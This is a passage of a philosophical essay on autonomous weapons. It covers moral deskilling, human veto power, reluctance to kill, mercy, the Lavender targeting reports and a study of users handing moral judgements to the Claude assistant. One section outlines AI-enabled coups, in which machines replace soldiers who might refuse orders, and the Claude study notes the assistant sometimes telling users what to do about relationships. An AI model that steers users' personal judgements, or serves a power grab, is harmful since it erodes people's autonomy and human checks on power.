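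She also claims that losing the skill makes wars worse. On her account, ideals of military virtue work as a kind of contract between soldiers and society. They lead soldiers to spare civilians and enemies to show each other some restraint as fellow professionals. They also give soldiers a way to make sense of what they have done, and civilians a reason to welcome them home. Where armies abandon these ideals, as in Cambodia, Rwanda and Srebrenica, she expects distrust and fear to last for generations after the fighting. Vallor (2014), in *Armed Robots and Military Virtue*, adds that rules of engagement get some of their force from the expectation that soldiers want to fight well. Armed robots could therefore harm soldiers and civilians even if they reduce casualties as promised.

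This claim is compatible with the assumption that the machine kills fewer innocent people, because the assumption covers only the machine's own decisions. Soldiers would still guard prisoners, search houses and run checkpoints, and officers would still write target profiles. If they no longer notice what matters morally, they may do these jobs worse. But it is uncertain whether deciding on strikes makes anyone better at guarding prisoners, and Vallor supports her claim with historical examples rather than measurements.

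### Who is fit to overrule the machine

Many proposals for regulating autonomous weapons would keep a human on the loop, supervising the machine with the power to veto its decisions. Vallor argues that this veto would soon be worth little. To deserve the authority to overrule a decision, a supervisor must be an expert in decisions of the same or a similar kind, and she can become one only by making them. Once machines make all such decisions, no one can gain that expertise. Vallor developed this argument about software that defends government networks and launches counter-attacks on intruders. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, extended it to weapons. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, quotes a passage from that paper in which Vallor asks what wisdom the people on the loop could offer the machines.

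A supervisor might still learn from supervising if she had time to think about each case, but Vallor points out that some weapons in use by 2013 gave the operator only a fraction of a second to veto, and that satellite links were too slow for combat between unmanned fighter aircraft. One person might also have to oversee dozens or hundreds of drones. If a hundred drones each find one target an hour, their supervisor has at most 36 seconds for each target. Vallor thinks such a job may leave less room for judgement than air traffic control does, and she doubts anyone could learn much moral skill from it.

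The shortest veto times may matter less than she suggests. A weapon that shoots down incoming rockets has to react in an instant, but its operator seldom has to weigh anyone's life against the shot. Little moral practice is lost when a machine takes over that task, less than with a weapon that hunts for people.

Even when a machine is more accurate than people are, a skilled supervisor can still prevent some of its wrongful strikes. Suppose that 25 of every thousand strikes would be wrongful, and that the supervisor vetoes 60 of every thousand. If she is good at spotting mistakes, her vetoes might stop ten of the wrongful strikes. If she chooses no better than chance, they will stop one or two, and her other vetoes will only let legitimate targets go.

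However, the premise about supervisors is too strong as a general rule. A good football referee may never have played at a high level, and editors often improve books that they could not have written. But referees have had long practice at refereeing. Officers could similarly practise supervising, for example by recording their own decision before seeing the machine's, then reviewing both once the facts are known. An officer supervising a hundred drones does not have time for this, so the premise is more convincing as an objection to how armies are likely to use supervisors than to supervision itself.

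Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe another kind of expertise, knowledge of the machine itself. An operator would get to know a system as a handler knows an animal, learning the signs that it is near its limits. She could then judge when to rely on it, even if no one can trace how it reaches its results. Wood and Rebera would deny such systems altogether to commanders who lack the honesty and self-knowledge to judge their own limits.

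This is a partial answer to Vallor, since people can learn about a machine by working with it. But Wood and Rebera also hold that judgement develops through experience. They contrast a veteran commander, who decides quickly and reliably, with a novice who uses up her capacity for judgement on the same decisions. An army could staff its first autonomous units with veterans who once made such decisions, but it is much less clear where their replacements would get the same experience.

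### Simulators and practice on real people

Officers might rehearse decisions about killing in simulators, as pilots rehearse engine failures, but Vallor thought it "highly questionable" that war games or virtual reality would be rich and grave enough to produce real virtue. She was firmer in her later paper. In another passage that Hovd quotes, she holds that soldiers cannot acquire military virtues in a classroom or a simulator, and that words like "courage" remain empty slogans outside the actual context of war.

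Her doubt is reasonable, because a trainee who wrongly fires in a simulator has killed nobody and knows it. But a simulator can provide the correction that real strikes often lack. A drone crew that killed the farmer might never have learned that his tubes were irrigation pipes, whereas an instructor can tell a trainee at once. If skill depends on learning from mistakes, as Vallor says, an officer might learn more from simulated decisions with correction than from the same number of real ones without it.

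Insisting on real practice also means that novices will make mistakes, and in this profession mistakes kill people. Trainee surgeons learn on patients too, but a hospital with a safer machine would struggle to justify to a patient that a trainee would operate so that surgeons as a group kept their skill.

### Whether war teaches the skill at all

Hovd thinks Vallor is wrong to treat military virtue as a separate kind of virtue, because courage in war is just courage in an unusual setting. A decent person who becomes a soldier already has most of what he needs and only has to learn how to apply it. If only war could teach military virtue, civilians could not judge what soldiers do, and it would be hard to justify letting Congress oversee the American military.

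Hovd also argues that the average modern soldier sees far too little combat to form moral habits from it, so few soldiers get the practice the deskilling argument depends on. He gives no figures, but the claim is plausible. Armies employ mechanics, clerks and cooks, and many soldiers serve only in peacetime. Even in a combat unit, a few people make most of the decisions about whom to attack. If those decisions were the only source of moral skill, most soldiers would have no moral skill to lose when machines took them over.

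Vallor's argument does not require most soldiers to have moral skill. She grants that many commanding officers may lack it, but says the danger of moral catastrophe rises greatly when no one in the chain of command has it. The argument therefore depends on how many experienced people an army needs for one of them to be present when something goes wrong, which neither Vallor nor Hovd estimates. Drone crews are probably among these experienced people, since some of them may face decisions about killing far more often than infantry soldiers do. Replacing drones with autonomous weapons would take this practice away from the people who now get most of it.

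Vallor treats Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot in the Vietnam War, as a model of military virtue. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai and a neighbouring hamlet. Thompson landed his helicopter between advancing soldiers and fleeing villagers. Hovd agrees that he is a model of military virtue, but points to his childhood in Georgia. Thompson's family valued discipline and integrity and condemned the racial discrimination around them, and he was a boy scout and was active in the Episcopal Church. Hovd suggests that a man with such a background could also supervise autonomous weapons well.

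We can't tell from Thompson's life alone which explanation is right, because he had both the upbringing and the military experience. Many Americans with similar childhoods presumably served in Vietnam without doing anything comparable. Hovd concedes that a good person may have to learn new practical skills in a new setting. The colonel's successor may be kind and honest and still not know how a frightened crowd looks through an infrared camera, or how a farmer loads a truck. If people can learn such things only by making decisions, a weaker version of Vallor's argument survives, in which the successor keeps his good character but is less able to act on it.

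### Whether the institution loses the skill

Hovd thinks that moral deskilling occurs mainly in institutions. He compares soldiers with basketball players. In 1951 the American professional league widened the lane in front of the basket from six feet to twelve. Very tall players kept all their abilities, but those abilities now counted for less. New weapons can change the conditions of military action in the same way, so that officers who are as skilled as before no longer understand what their army is doing.

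Hovd worries most about scale, because an army with autonomous weapons can kill many more people without recruiting more soldiers. He thinks something similar happened in the American drone programme. Drones made air strikes less expensive and less politically risky, and the government carried out more of them. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the strikes by arguing that the technology was not unlawful in itself and that killing enemy leaders from the air was an old practice. Hovd objects that this reasoning leaves out scale, including how living under armed aircraft affects civilians. He therefore expects the worst deskilling among military leaders, who are responsible for the whole operation.

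On this view, an army loses little if its soldiers' moral know-how moves into rules and the design of weapons, provided that the institution keeps it. That contradicts Vallor's claim that the skill is valuable in itself. It also suggests a different remedy, since better training for operators will not help much if headquarters reviews strikes one at a time and never considers their total effect. But an institution can only notice such a problem if someone in it does. For example, a staff officer has to see that a rule written for fifty strikes a year no longer suits five thousand. Hovd's army therefore still needs people with moral skill, though perhaps fewer of them and in more senior posts.

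### Mercy through a drone's camera

Robert Sparrow has argued that courage, loyalty, honour and mercy have little place in the work of a distant drone crew. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, reply with a case from Ukraine. In 2023, Ukrainian drones were hunting Ruslan Anitin, a Russian conscript, through his trenches when he raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated. Officers of their brigade conferred and ordered them to take him prisoner, and he was soon in Ukrainian custody. The pilot who had first made contact said that he felt sorry for Anitin, even though he was an enemy who had killed Ukrainians.

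Rebera and Wood also argue that courage is not only about physical danger, because soldiers often fear disgrace or failing their comrades more than death. They think distance can even help, since a crew that is not under fire has more time to deliberate and can fairly be held to a higher standard. In their view, the armed forces mainly need new examples of the old virtues, such as the story of Anitin's surrender.

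These points answer the claim that distance destroys virtue, but Vallor's argument is about practice. Anitin lived because people were deciding whether to kill him and could change their minds. An autonomous weapon might also have spared him if its designers had prepared it to recognise surrender, but then no pilot would have hesitated or learned anything from the encounter. The case partly supports her argument, since it suggests that drones still let soldiers practise mercy. It is only one case, though, and probably well known because it was unusual.

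### Different skills, or better ones

Vallor thinks that machines can also help people develop moral skill, which she calls *moral upskilling*. In her paper on deskilling and upskilling, she writes that information technology offers rich possibilities for this, but that people have made little use of them and market and cultural forces do not favour them. In an earlier paper, she suggests that software could draw soldiers' attention to morally important features of a battlefield, or show them where their pattern of decisions departs from norms of honour and restraint. She also proposes in that paper that automation be limited to tasks that people do very badly.

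Such software might alert the officer watching the truck that the second passenger is the size of a child. At the end of the month, it might show her that she fires sooner on night shifts. She would still decide each case, so the software would improve her practice instead of replacing it. Whether AI causes deskilling would then depend on whether it informs the decider or takes her place.

The theologian Nigel Biggar is more relaxed about the change and expects soldiers who work with AI to be "differently skilled". Rebera and Wood suggest that the skills they might need include staying alert to the limits of their systems and not trusting an algorithm over the word of a comrade, especially a subordinate.

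Guha and Galliott (2023), in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, agree that the question is important but doubt that deskilling is the right concept for it. There is some reason for their doubt. People agree much less about what a morally skilled officer can do than about what a machinist could do before he lost his trade, such as cutting a part to a given size.

Guha and Galliott also think the debate confuses the warrior with the soldier. In common usage, a warrior fights by a personal code of honour, while a soldier serves an organisation under law and orders. If law and discipline are mainly what restrain soldiers, an army could stay restrained even as personal virtue fades. Vallor would say that laws need people who can apply them, and My Lai shows how badly discipline can fail. Only evidence could answer Guha and Galliott's remaining objection, that the whole concern rests on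 a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons.

Güneysu's 2026 paper, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, restates Vallor's argument as a prediction about military culture. It predicts that soldiers will become overconfident in autonomous weapons and come to see moral checks on the machine's decisions as redundant. They will then slacken, and new recruits will train to a lower standard. Güneysu worries less about a single war crime than about an army that has the military virtues only in name. Güneysu responds to Biggar that soldiers with different skills may simply have lesser ones, and to Guha and Galliott that deskilling is well documented in other sectors, such as nursing, so it is natural to expect it in the armed forces.

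The reply to Biggar is fair, but the reply to Guha and Galliott moves too quickly from technical skill to moral skill. Güneysu also claims to see early signs of moral deskilling among Israeli soldiers in Gaza, who mocked the dead and filmed demolitions while their army used AI to produce targets at unprecedented speed. But Güneysu says further research must establish how much of the dehumanization is due to AI, and mentions the army's culture and rules of engagement as other causes. Mocking the dead is also better evidence of cruelty than of lost skill, and soldiers did it long before they had AI.

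### What researchers have measured

Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence of technical deskilling. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The study was observational, so some other change at the centres may explain part of the fall.

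Finding an adenoma and noticing that a boy has climbed into a truck both depend partly on attention. The Polish result therefore gives some support to the idea that people look less carefully once they are used to having a machine detect things for them, but it is not evidence that they become worse at deciding what to do about what they see.

Evidence on moral deskilling is scarce. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, covered 937 papers, of which 584 were empirical. Only 21 of the empirical papers focused on AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The literature on moral deskilling, including Vallor's two papers, was mainly conceptual and narrative, with a smaller number of systematic reviews. The one experiment they mention on moral deskilling was a classroom study without full experimental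 controls, and it found a modest effect. Žnidarič and colleagues found little direct evidence even though they included only papers that reported or proposed negative effects.

The review by Žnidarič and colleagues fits Vallor's hopes for upskilling somewhat better. In the educational research they describe, AI often improves learning when it supports students' own thinking, but the benefit shrinks or disappears when AI does the thinking for them. This research concerns learning in general, but its results would be expected if learning depends on practice.

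Chatbot conversations can show how often people voluntarily hand over value judgements. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They looked for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, and for ones in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. In some, the assistant called another person "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship.

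Even the most common severe cases, those involving distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and severe delegation of moral judgement was rarer still. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships and lifestyle. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases of all kinds seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Users also rated these cases more favourably than average, which suggests that many people like being relieved of these judgements.

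However, people can delegate a judgement without losing the ability to make it. Sharma and colleagues say that they measured outcomes, not capacities. They add that losing a skill does not always matter, as when someone who has GPS forgets how to navigate by the stars. Some users sent messages that the assistant had written and later regretted it. One said, "I should have listened to my own intuition". Their regret suggests they could still judge for themselves.

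### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would measure whether people make worse moral decisions after a machine has made such decisions for them. Researchers could randomly divide officers in training into two groups for a year. One group would decide simulated strikes, with instructors correcting them, while the other supervised a machine that decided the same strikes. All the officers would decide new cases without the machine before the year began, when it ended, and some months later.

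The researchers should score noticing, judging and acting separately. They could record whether an officer mentions the boy in the truck, or a man with raised hands, unprompted. Experienced reviewers who knew all the facts but not which group she was in could assess her decision and reasons. The researchers could test whether she acts on her judgement by having the machine or a superior recommend an attack she has called wrong. They would also need to give her a simple recognition test, such as telling rockets from pipes, because a decline in recognition alone would be technical deskilling of the kind the Polish doctors seem to have suffered.

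On Vallor's argument, the supervisors would fall behind in noticing and judging even if both groups recognised rockets equally well. Equal performance on everything would support Hovd's view that soldiers bring their moral skill from ordinary life. To test his claim about institutions, researchers would also have to study whether commanders at headquarters reconsider their rules as the number of strikes grows.

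Such a test could still fail for reasons unrelated to the officers. If the reviewers disagreed with one another about most cases, there would be no agreed standard for scoring the officers' skill. Vallor could also dismiss a finding of no lost skill, because the experiment would rely on simulators, which she thinks lack the gravity of war. Military records might help if crews logged the attacks they called off and their reasons. Researchers could then follow the same officers as their units adopted autonomous weapons, and see what they did when they had to decide for themselves again.

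## Why reluctance to kill matters, and the power to hold fire

An officer may keep all her moral skill and still feel nothing when she sees a man die on her screen. Critics of delegation would count that as a loss for two reasons, which people often confuse. One is that it is fitting to feel the gravity of killing, as it is to grieve a death in the family. The other is that people who find killing hard do less of it. Either could be true without the other. Grief is fitting even though it brings nobody back, and a soldier's reluctance might save lives even if it were only a reflex.

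### What remains after a justified killing

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Every witness regrets the accident, but the driver regrets it in a way no witness can, because he hit the child. Williams called this *agent-regret*. The driver's friends will rightly tell him he is not to blame, yet they would have doubts about him if he agreed too readily.

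Agent-regret suits a careful drone crew that mistook the farmer's pipes for rockets. It fits less well when the man really was carrying rockets, since the crew meant to kill him and would do it again. Williams, in *Politics and Moral Character*, discusses deliberate acts, such as a politician's lies, broken promises and threats in a good cause. He contrasts the politician with someone who breaks a routine promise to save a drowning child. It would be unreasonable for her to feel uneasy afterwards, and once she explains, the person she let down has no complaint. But the politician's victims can still justly complain, even if he did the right thing and never doubted it. Williams calls what is left over a moral remainder, and thinks it is most likely when someone overrides a right for the sake of good consequences.

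In Michael Walzer's 1973 essay on "dirty hands", a politician orders the torture of a captured rebel who may know where bombs are hidden in a city's apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the politician may be right to give the order and still be guilty of a wrong, and that a good man would feel that guilt rather than pretend his hands were clean. It troubles Walzer that nobody punishes such a politician. He contrasts the politician with the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who accept execution for a killing they believe was justified.

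These ideas apply most clearly to civilians. An officer who lawfully accepts that a strike will kill a bystander has overridden that person's right, and the bystander's family has a legitimate complaint even if the officer decided correctly. On the usual view of war, however, an enemy fighter has no right not to be attacked by his enemies, so killing him gives his family no such complaint. If it is still fitting for the officer to feel the gravity of killing him, the reason must be simpler, perhaps that she ended the only life he had.

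The colonel who approved a target profile can still feel this. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, sees no reason to think that people who program or activate such weapons fail to grasp the gravity of what they do. He suggests the weapon's power might weigh on them especially heavily. He is right that delegation leaves someone who can feel the burden, but the colonel would have to feel it about a category of people, most of whom she will never see.

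### Penance after Hastings

Medieval bishops dealt with a similar difficulty. A seventh-century handbook attributed to Theodore, archbishop of Canterbury, set forty days' penance for killing a man in a public war. Within a few years of the battle of Hastings in 1066, the Norman bishops, with the approval of a papal legate, issued a much more detailed scale of penances for William the Conqueror's soldiers, even though they had fought for their own lord in a campaign the pope is said to have supported.

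| What the soldier had done | Penance |
|---|---|
| Killed men and knew how many | One year for each |
| Struck men without knowing whether they died | Forty days for each |
| Lost count of those he had struck or killed | One day a week for life, or building or endowing a church |
| Shot arrows, and so could not know how many he had killed | Three Lents |
| Struck nobody but wanted to | Three days |

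The archers' position was closest to the colonel's. They had shot at a mass of men and could not say whom they had killed, but the bishops did not excuse them for that reason. This counts against the idea that people feel the gravity of killing only when they have a particular victim in mind. It also suggests that an institution may have to impose some of that gravity. An archer who never saw a man fall might have thought little about the battle if nobody had told him to fast.

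It is uncertain what the bishops were punishing. They may have assumed that men in battle give way to hatred or greed, and the three days' penance for wanting to strike someone suggests that they cared about what a soldier wanted as well as what he did. William also had political reasons to show remorse to the country he had conquered. Later theologians taught that a soldier who kills in a just war with the right intention commits no sin, and the practice died out. The penances show that a warlike society could hold men answerable for lawful killing, but not that it was right to do so.

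### A right that combatants give up only to one another

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, go further and make the capacity to grasp the gravity of killing a condition of being allowed to kill. They start from the traditional view that soldiers on both sides of a war may kill each other. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and this sometimes means giving up a right that would stop those institutions from working. A tourist, for example, has to obey the local police.
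2. A person who enlists gives up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who keep to the rules of war. He gains the same permission against them. This exchange is the *martial contract*, though nobody signs it.
3. Only someone who can have duties can receive such a permission, because she must be able to judge whether to use it.
4. That judgement requires an understanding of what a life is worth, which people get from knowing that they will die and from caring about their own plans. A machine has neither.
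5. Soldiers therefore cannot have given up their right to a machine, and an officer who sends one against them breaks the contract.

An officer cannot transfer her permission to kill to a machine, just as an accountant who is allowed to read a client's papers cannot send them to another firm. Skerker and colleagues conclude that a wounded volunteer soldier has no reason to resent the enemy soldier who shot him, but can reasonably resent an officer who sent a machine to do it.

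This is a complaint on behalf of the person attacked, who on this account is owed an attacker who could suffer over the decision and feel agent-regret afterwards. But Skerker and colleagues require only the capacity for these feelings. A missile officer on a submarine who never sees the people he kills meets the condition even if he launches while thinking about something else. The argument may show that a human has to decide, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to feel anything.

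In the Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), Michael Robillard concludes, much as Baker does, that there are "no killer robots, just us". If they are right, the enemy soldier has been dealing with people all along. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have a moral relationship with those who use a weapon, not with those who designed it. They argue that otherwise a soldier could be entitled to shoot a retired engineer for work he did on an aircraft thirty years earlier. This reply rules out a moral relationship with the engineer, but not with the colonel, who chooses to use the weapon. To rule that out too, they have to add that the machine, not the colonel, targets each person.

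Because of that addition, a machine that could tell a fighter from a farmer would break the contract in this way, but a mine that kills whoever steps on it would not, since Skerker and colleagues accept that a crude weapon is only a tool. There are other good reasons to object to mines, but it is odd for an account of respect to find this fault only in the more discriminating weapon. The contract also covers some fighters better than others. It covers volunteers, but conscripts need a further argument, and irregular fighters are covered only if they wear uniforms and carry their arms openly, so the man in the pickup truck may never have been a party to it. Skerker and colleagues take no position on whether their objection outweighs the lives that a better machine would save.

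### How reluctance might restrain

Williams wanted reluctant politicians because, he argued, only people who dislike doing a disagreeable thing when it is necessary are likely to avoid doing it when it isn't. Nobody is simply disposed to get such decisions right. Judgement depends on habits of feeling and, in a group, on which hesitations people can raise and expect others to hear. A habit of reluctance is therefore "an essential obstacle against the happy acceptance of the intolerable". Williams wanted this reluctance to make politicians less ruthless, not just gloomier.

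The remark about groups matters for delegation because a committee may approve a target profile. If some members have watched people die on a drone's camera feed, they may ask whether the army needs the profile at all, and the others may take the question seriously. In a committee whose members know killing only as an error rate, anyone who asked this might seem to have misunderstood the committee's task.

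In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, proposed a way to make an American president feel the gravity of nuclear war. Surgeons would implant the launch codes beside a volunteer's heart, and the president would have to kill him with a knife to get them. Fisher reported that friends in the Pentagon were horrified. They objected that having to kill someone might distort the president's judgement and he might never launch.

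Williams's essay contains a warning about such schemes. He rejects the principle that people should order only what they would be prepared to do themselves, because politicians who were prepared to do it "might be far too willing to order it". Bringing leaders closer to killing restrains only those who find it hard, and the president to fear is one who could use the knife calmly. It might even favour such leaders, if the others resign or never seek the job.

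### The freedom not to shoot

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry*, argues that the moral difference between a soldier and an autonomous weapon is that the soldier can refuse to kill. Suppose someone decides in advance that people of a certain kind should die. Each soldier sent to carry out the order can still decide not to kill the person in front of him. An autonomous weapon attacks once it has selected a person, so nobody can revise the decision at the last moment. This argument works even if the machine only executes its programmers' decisions, a view Leveringhaus had accepted in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots* (2016).

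Walzer collected examples of such restraint in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but this man looked to him like a fellow creature, and he did not fire. In the First World War, the Italian officer Emilio Lussu had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu found he couldn't shoot and asked the corporal beside him whether he would, but the corporal refused too.

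Robert Graves, a British officer in the same war, saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to his sergeant, saying that the sergeant was the better shot. The sergeant killed the German, and Graves did not stay to watch. Reluctance alone did not save the man, because Graves could pass the job to someone else. An autonomous weapon would always be available to take the job, and it would never refuse as Lussu's corporal did.

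Leveringhaus accepts that a soldier who fires in such cases wrongs nobody. Pity and mercy can still make it better to spare an enemy whom the soldier is permitted to kill, particularly since many soldiers die only because they were in the wrong place. He admits that a bomber pilot at 15,000 feet has little chance to feel pity, though even he must decide whether to release the bomb. Because nobody owes mercy to an enemy fighter, Leveringhaus concedes that saving enough lives could justify giving up mercy. He asks only that the gain be large and that defenders of the weapons prove it.

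Heller doubts that this kind of mercy is good at all. He takes another of Walzer's cases, in which British soldiers at Anzio in 1944 saw a German strolling in the spring sunshine and chose to frighten him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed, because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German might have gone on to execute prisoners, and that an army whose soldiers often spared the enemy would lose, which would be bad if it was defending its country. The Anzio soldiers could not have known what the German would do, but a soldier who fires doesn't know either. Heller's point about frequent mercy is harder to answer, because mercy towards enemies who are still fighting has to remain an exception.

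### How often soldiers hold back

If soldiers rarely spare anyone, replacing them with machines would remove little restraint. The best-known evidence that soldiers often do spare people comes from S.L.A. Marshall, an American army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that on average no more than about 15% of American infantrymen in the Second World War had fired at the enemy in an engagement, and 25% in the best companies. He said he based these figures on interviews with whole companies soon after combat. In 1988, the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of such statistics, and that an officer who had accompanied Marshall could not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired.

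Few historians now rely on Marshall's percentages. Even correct percentages would not measure mercy, because a soldier may hold his fire out of terror or because he can't see anyone to shoot at. Heller, by contrast, cites a figure that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill when the law allows it. But that figure is based on a Vietnam statistic about soldiers who shot at the enemy, and soldiers can aim to miss. If firing rates did rise between the two wars, training is a likely reason, which would mean that armies can reduce reluctance without using machines.

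Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes a 2017 experiment by Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and his colleagues. They gave 317 students ten ladybirds each, in plastic capsules, and a machine that appeared to grind the insects up but left them unharmed. The students were told to kill at least two, supposedly to test the machine, and could kill all ten. Those who sat two feet from the machine chose to kill fewer than those who operated it from elsewhere over a video link.

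Telling some of the remote students that the machine was on the other side of the country made no significant difference. According to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), students who killed more reported fewer negative emotions about it. Either the killing troubled them less from the start or they got used to it.

The experiment supports only the modest claim that people hold back less when they are not present. Killing insects for a researcher is very different from killing people in a war, and armies have killed from a distance for centuries. The students also chose each ladybird themselves, so they resembled drone crews more than users of an autonomous weapon. The researchers could have tested delegation by letting some students choose in advance how many ladybirds to kill and then go home.

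### Lavender

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza. They described Lavender, a system that rated how likely a person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that the army treated Lavender's output almost as an order, although it knew from a sample check that about one in ten of those people had been marked by mistake.

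One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and that he added nothing but a stamp of approval. Two of the officers said the army allowed strikes on junior militants that would kill up to fifteen or twenty civilians. Another officer said the machine "did it coldly" and "that made it easier." He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

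The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Later reporting supports part of what the officers said. In December 2024 the *New York Times*, drawing on military records and interviews with more than a hundred soldiers and officials, reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to twenty civilians in a strike. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972* and Local Call reported that an Israeli military database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025, when about 53,000 people had been killed in Gaza. The army disputed the figures. The figures cover the whole campaign, and some of the other dead may also have been fighters, so they cannot show how many people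 died because of Lavender.

People approved each of Lavender's targets and other people dropped the bombs, so it was not an autonomous weapon. If the accounts are accurate, human approval of each strike restrained very little when the officer giving it had twenty seconds and did not feel that he was deciding. Commanders, not software, also gave the order about civilian casualties. The testimony about coldness supports both sides. The officer found it easier to approve deaths because the machine felt nothing, which is what critics of delegation fear. He also believed that grieving men would have chosen worse, which is a common argument for machines.

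### Soldiers who will not fire on a crowd

Soldiers' refusal to fire can protect people from their own government as well as from an enemy army. In February 1917 soldiers of the Volynsky regiment, who had shot at demonstrators in Petrograd the day before, refused to shoot again and joined the demonstrators. The Tsar abdicated within days. In October 1989 the East German security forces let some 70,000 people march through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

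This check often fails. Also in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led the soldiers in. It is hard to tell how much refusals achieve, because soldiers are more likely to desert a government that already seems to be losing. But even the Chinese government had to find units that would obey, and a ruler who has to worry about that may hesitate to give the order.

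Several writers have recently argued that AI could remove a ruler's worry that people will refuse orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that machines could do the work of those who might refuse. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, similarly wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to what people will do.

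This concern remains even if machines kill fewer innocent people in ordinary wartime strikes. An army's machines could make fewer mistakes than its soldiers for twenty years and then fire on a crowd in the capital because someone ordered them to. However, in this argument a soldier's agency matters only as a means of protecting the crowd. The argument also doesn't require a person to decide every strike on a rocket launcher. A country could keep the check by using people for policing and for guarding its capital, provided that the army could not simply bring its machines home.

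### The soldier whom critics imagine

Heller thinks that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, reasons well, controls his anger and acts on his conclusions. Real soldiers in a firefight rarely think about what it means to take a life, because they are trying to stay alive. Compassion also cannot prevent mistakes, since a soldier who takes a farmer for a fighter sees no reason to spare him as a civilian. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. He also cites a list of twenty places where armed groups or governments were intentionally killing more than a thousand civilians a year, and infers that soldiers are far more likely to obey an unlawful order than to refuse it.

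The figures on massacres are strong evidence that soldiers often fail to refuse. They do not show how many massacres never happened because a commander expected soldiers to refuse, since nobody records those. Heller's argument is stronger on misidentification, where reluctance can help only by making a crew look again.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argues that a soldier's emotions do more harm than good. He says fear makes soldiers shoot too early and anger makes them take revenge, whereas a robot that does not need to protect itself can wait for certainty before firing. Arkin relies partly on an American army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, and only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that all civilians deserved dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment as those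 with low levels.

Experiments on ordinary people also complicate the idea that moral feeling restrains violence. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) found that seeing victims as less than human makes people readier to hurt them for gain, but not when people think the victims deserve to suffer. Kelman named dehumanization as one of the processes behind mass killing, but removing it would not restrain a soldier who wants revenge, because he already sees his enemy as a person and hates him. Taking the other person seriously can lead to rage as well as reluctance, so an army that keeps human deciders because they can show mercy must also accept that they can act in anger.

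### Whether a rule can show mercy or refuse

Arkin proposes programming restraint into the robot. His design includes an "ethical governor", software that blocks an attack if it would break the laws of war. In Heller's description, the most basic rules would stay in the robot's long-term memory, and two people would have to approve any change to them. Such a machine would not fire on anyone it had identified as a civilian, even if its commander ordered it to. Where the law already requires restraint, as with prisoners and the wounded, this kind of rule could restrain a machine as much as conscience restrains a soldier, and more reliably, as long as the machine recognises these people.

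Mercy towards a lawful target is harder to put into a rule. Engineers could program a weapon to spare anyone who is bathing or undressed, and Graves's German would have lived. But once the enemy learned of the rule, his soldiers could take off their shirts to cross open ground safely. Orwell's mercy was hard to exploit partly because nobody could count on it. A weapon that spared one target in twenty at random would be just as hard to exploit, and would save as many lives as human mercy shown equally often. But nobody would have looked at one of those men and found a reason not to kill him, and that matters only if felt gravity has a value apart from the lives it saves.

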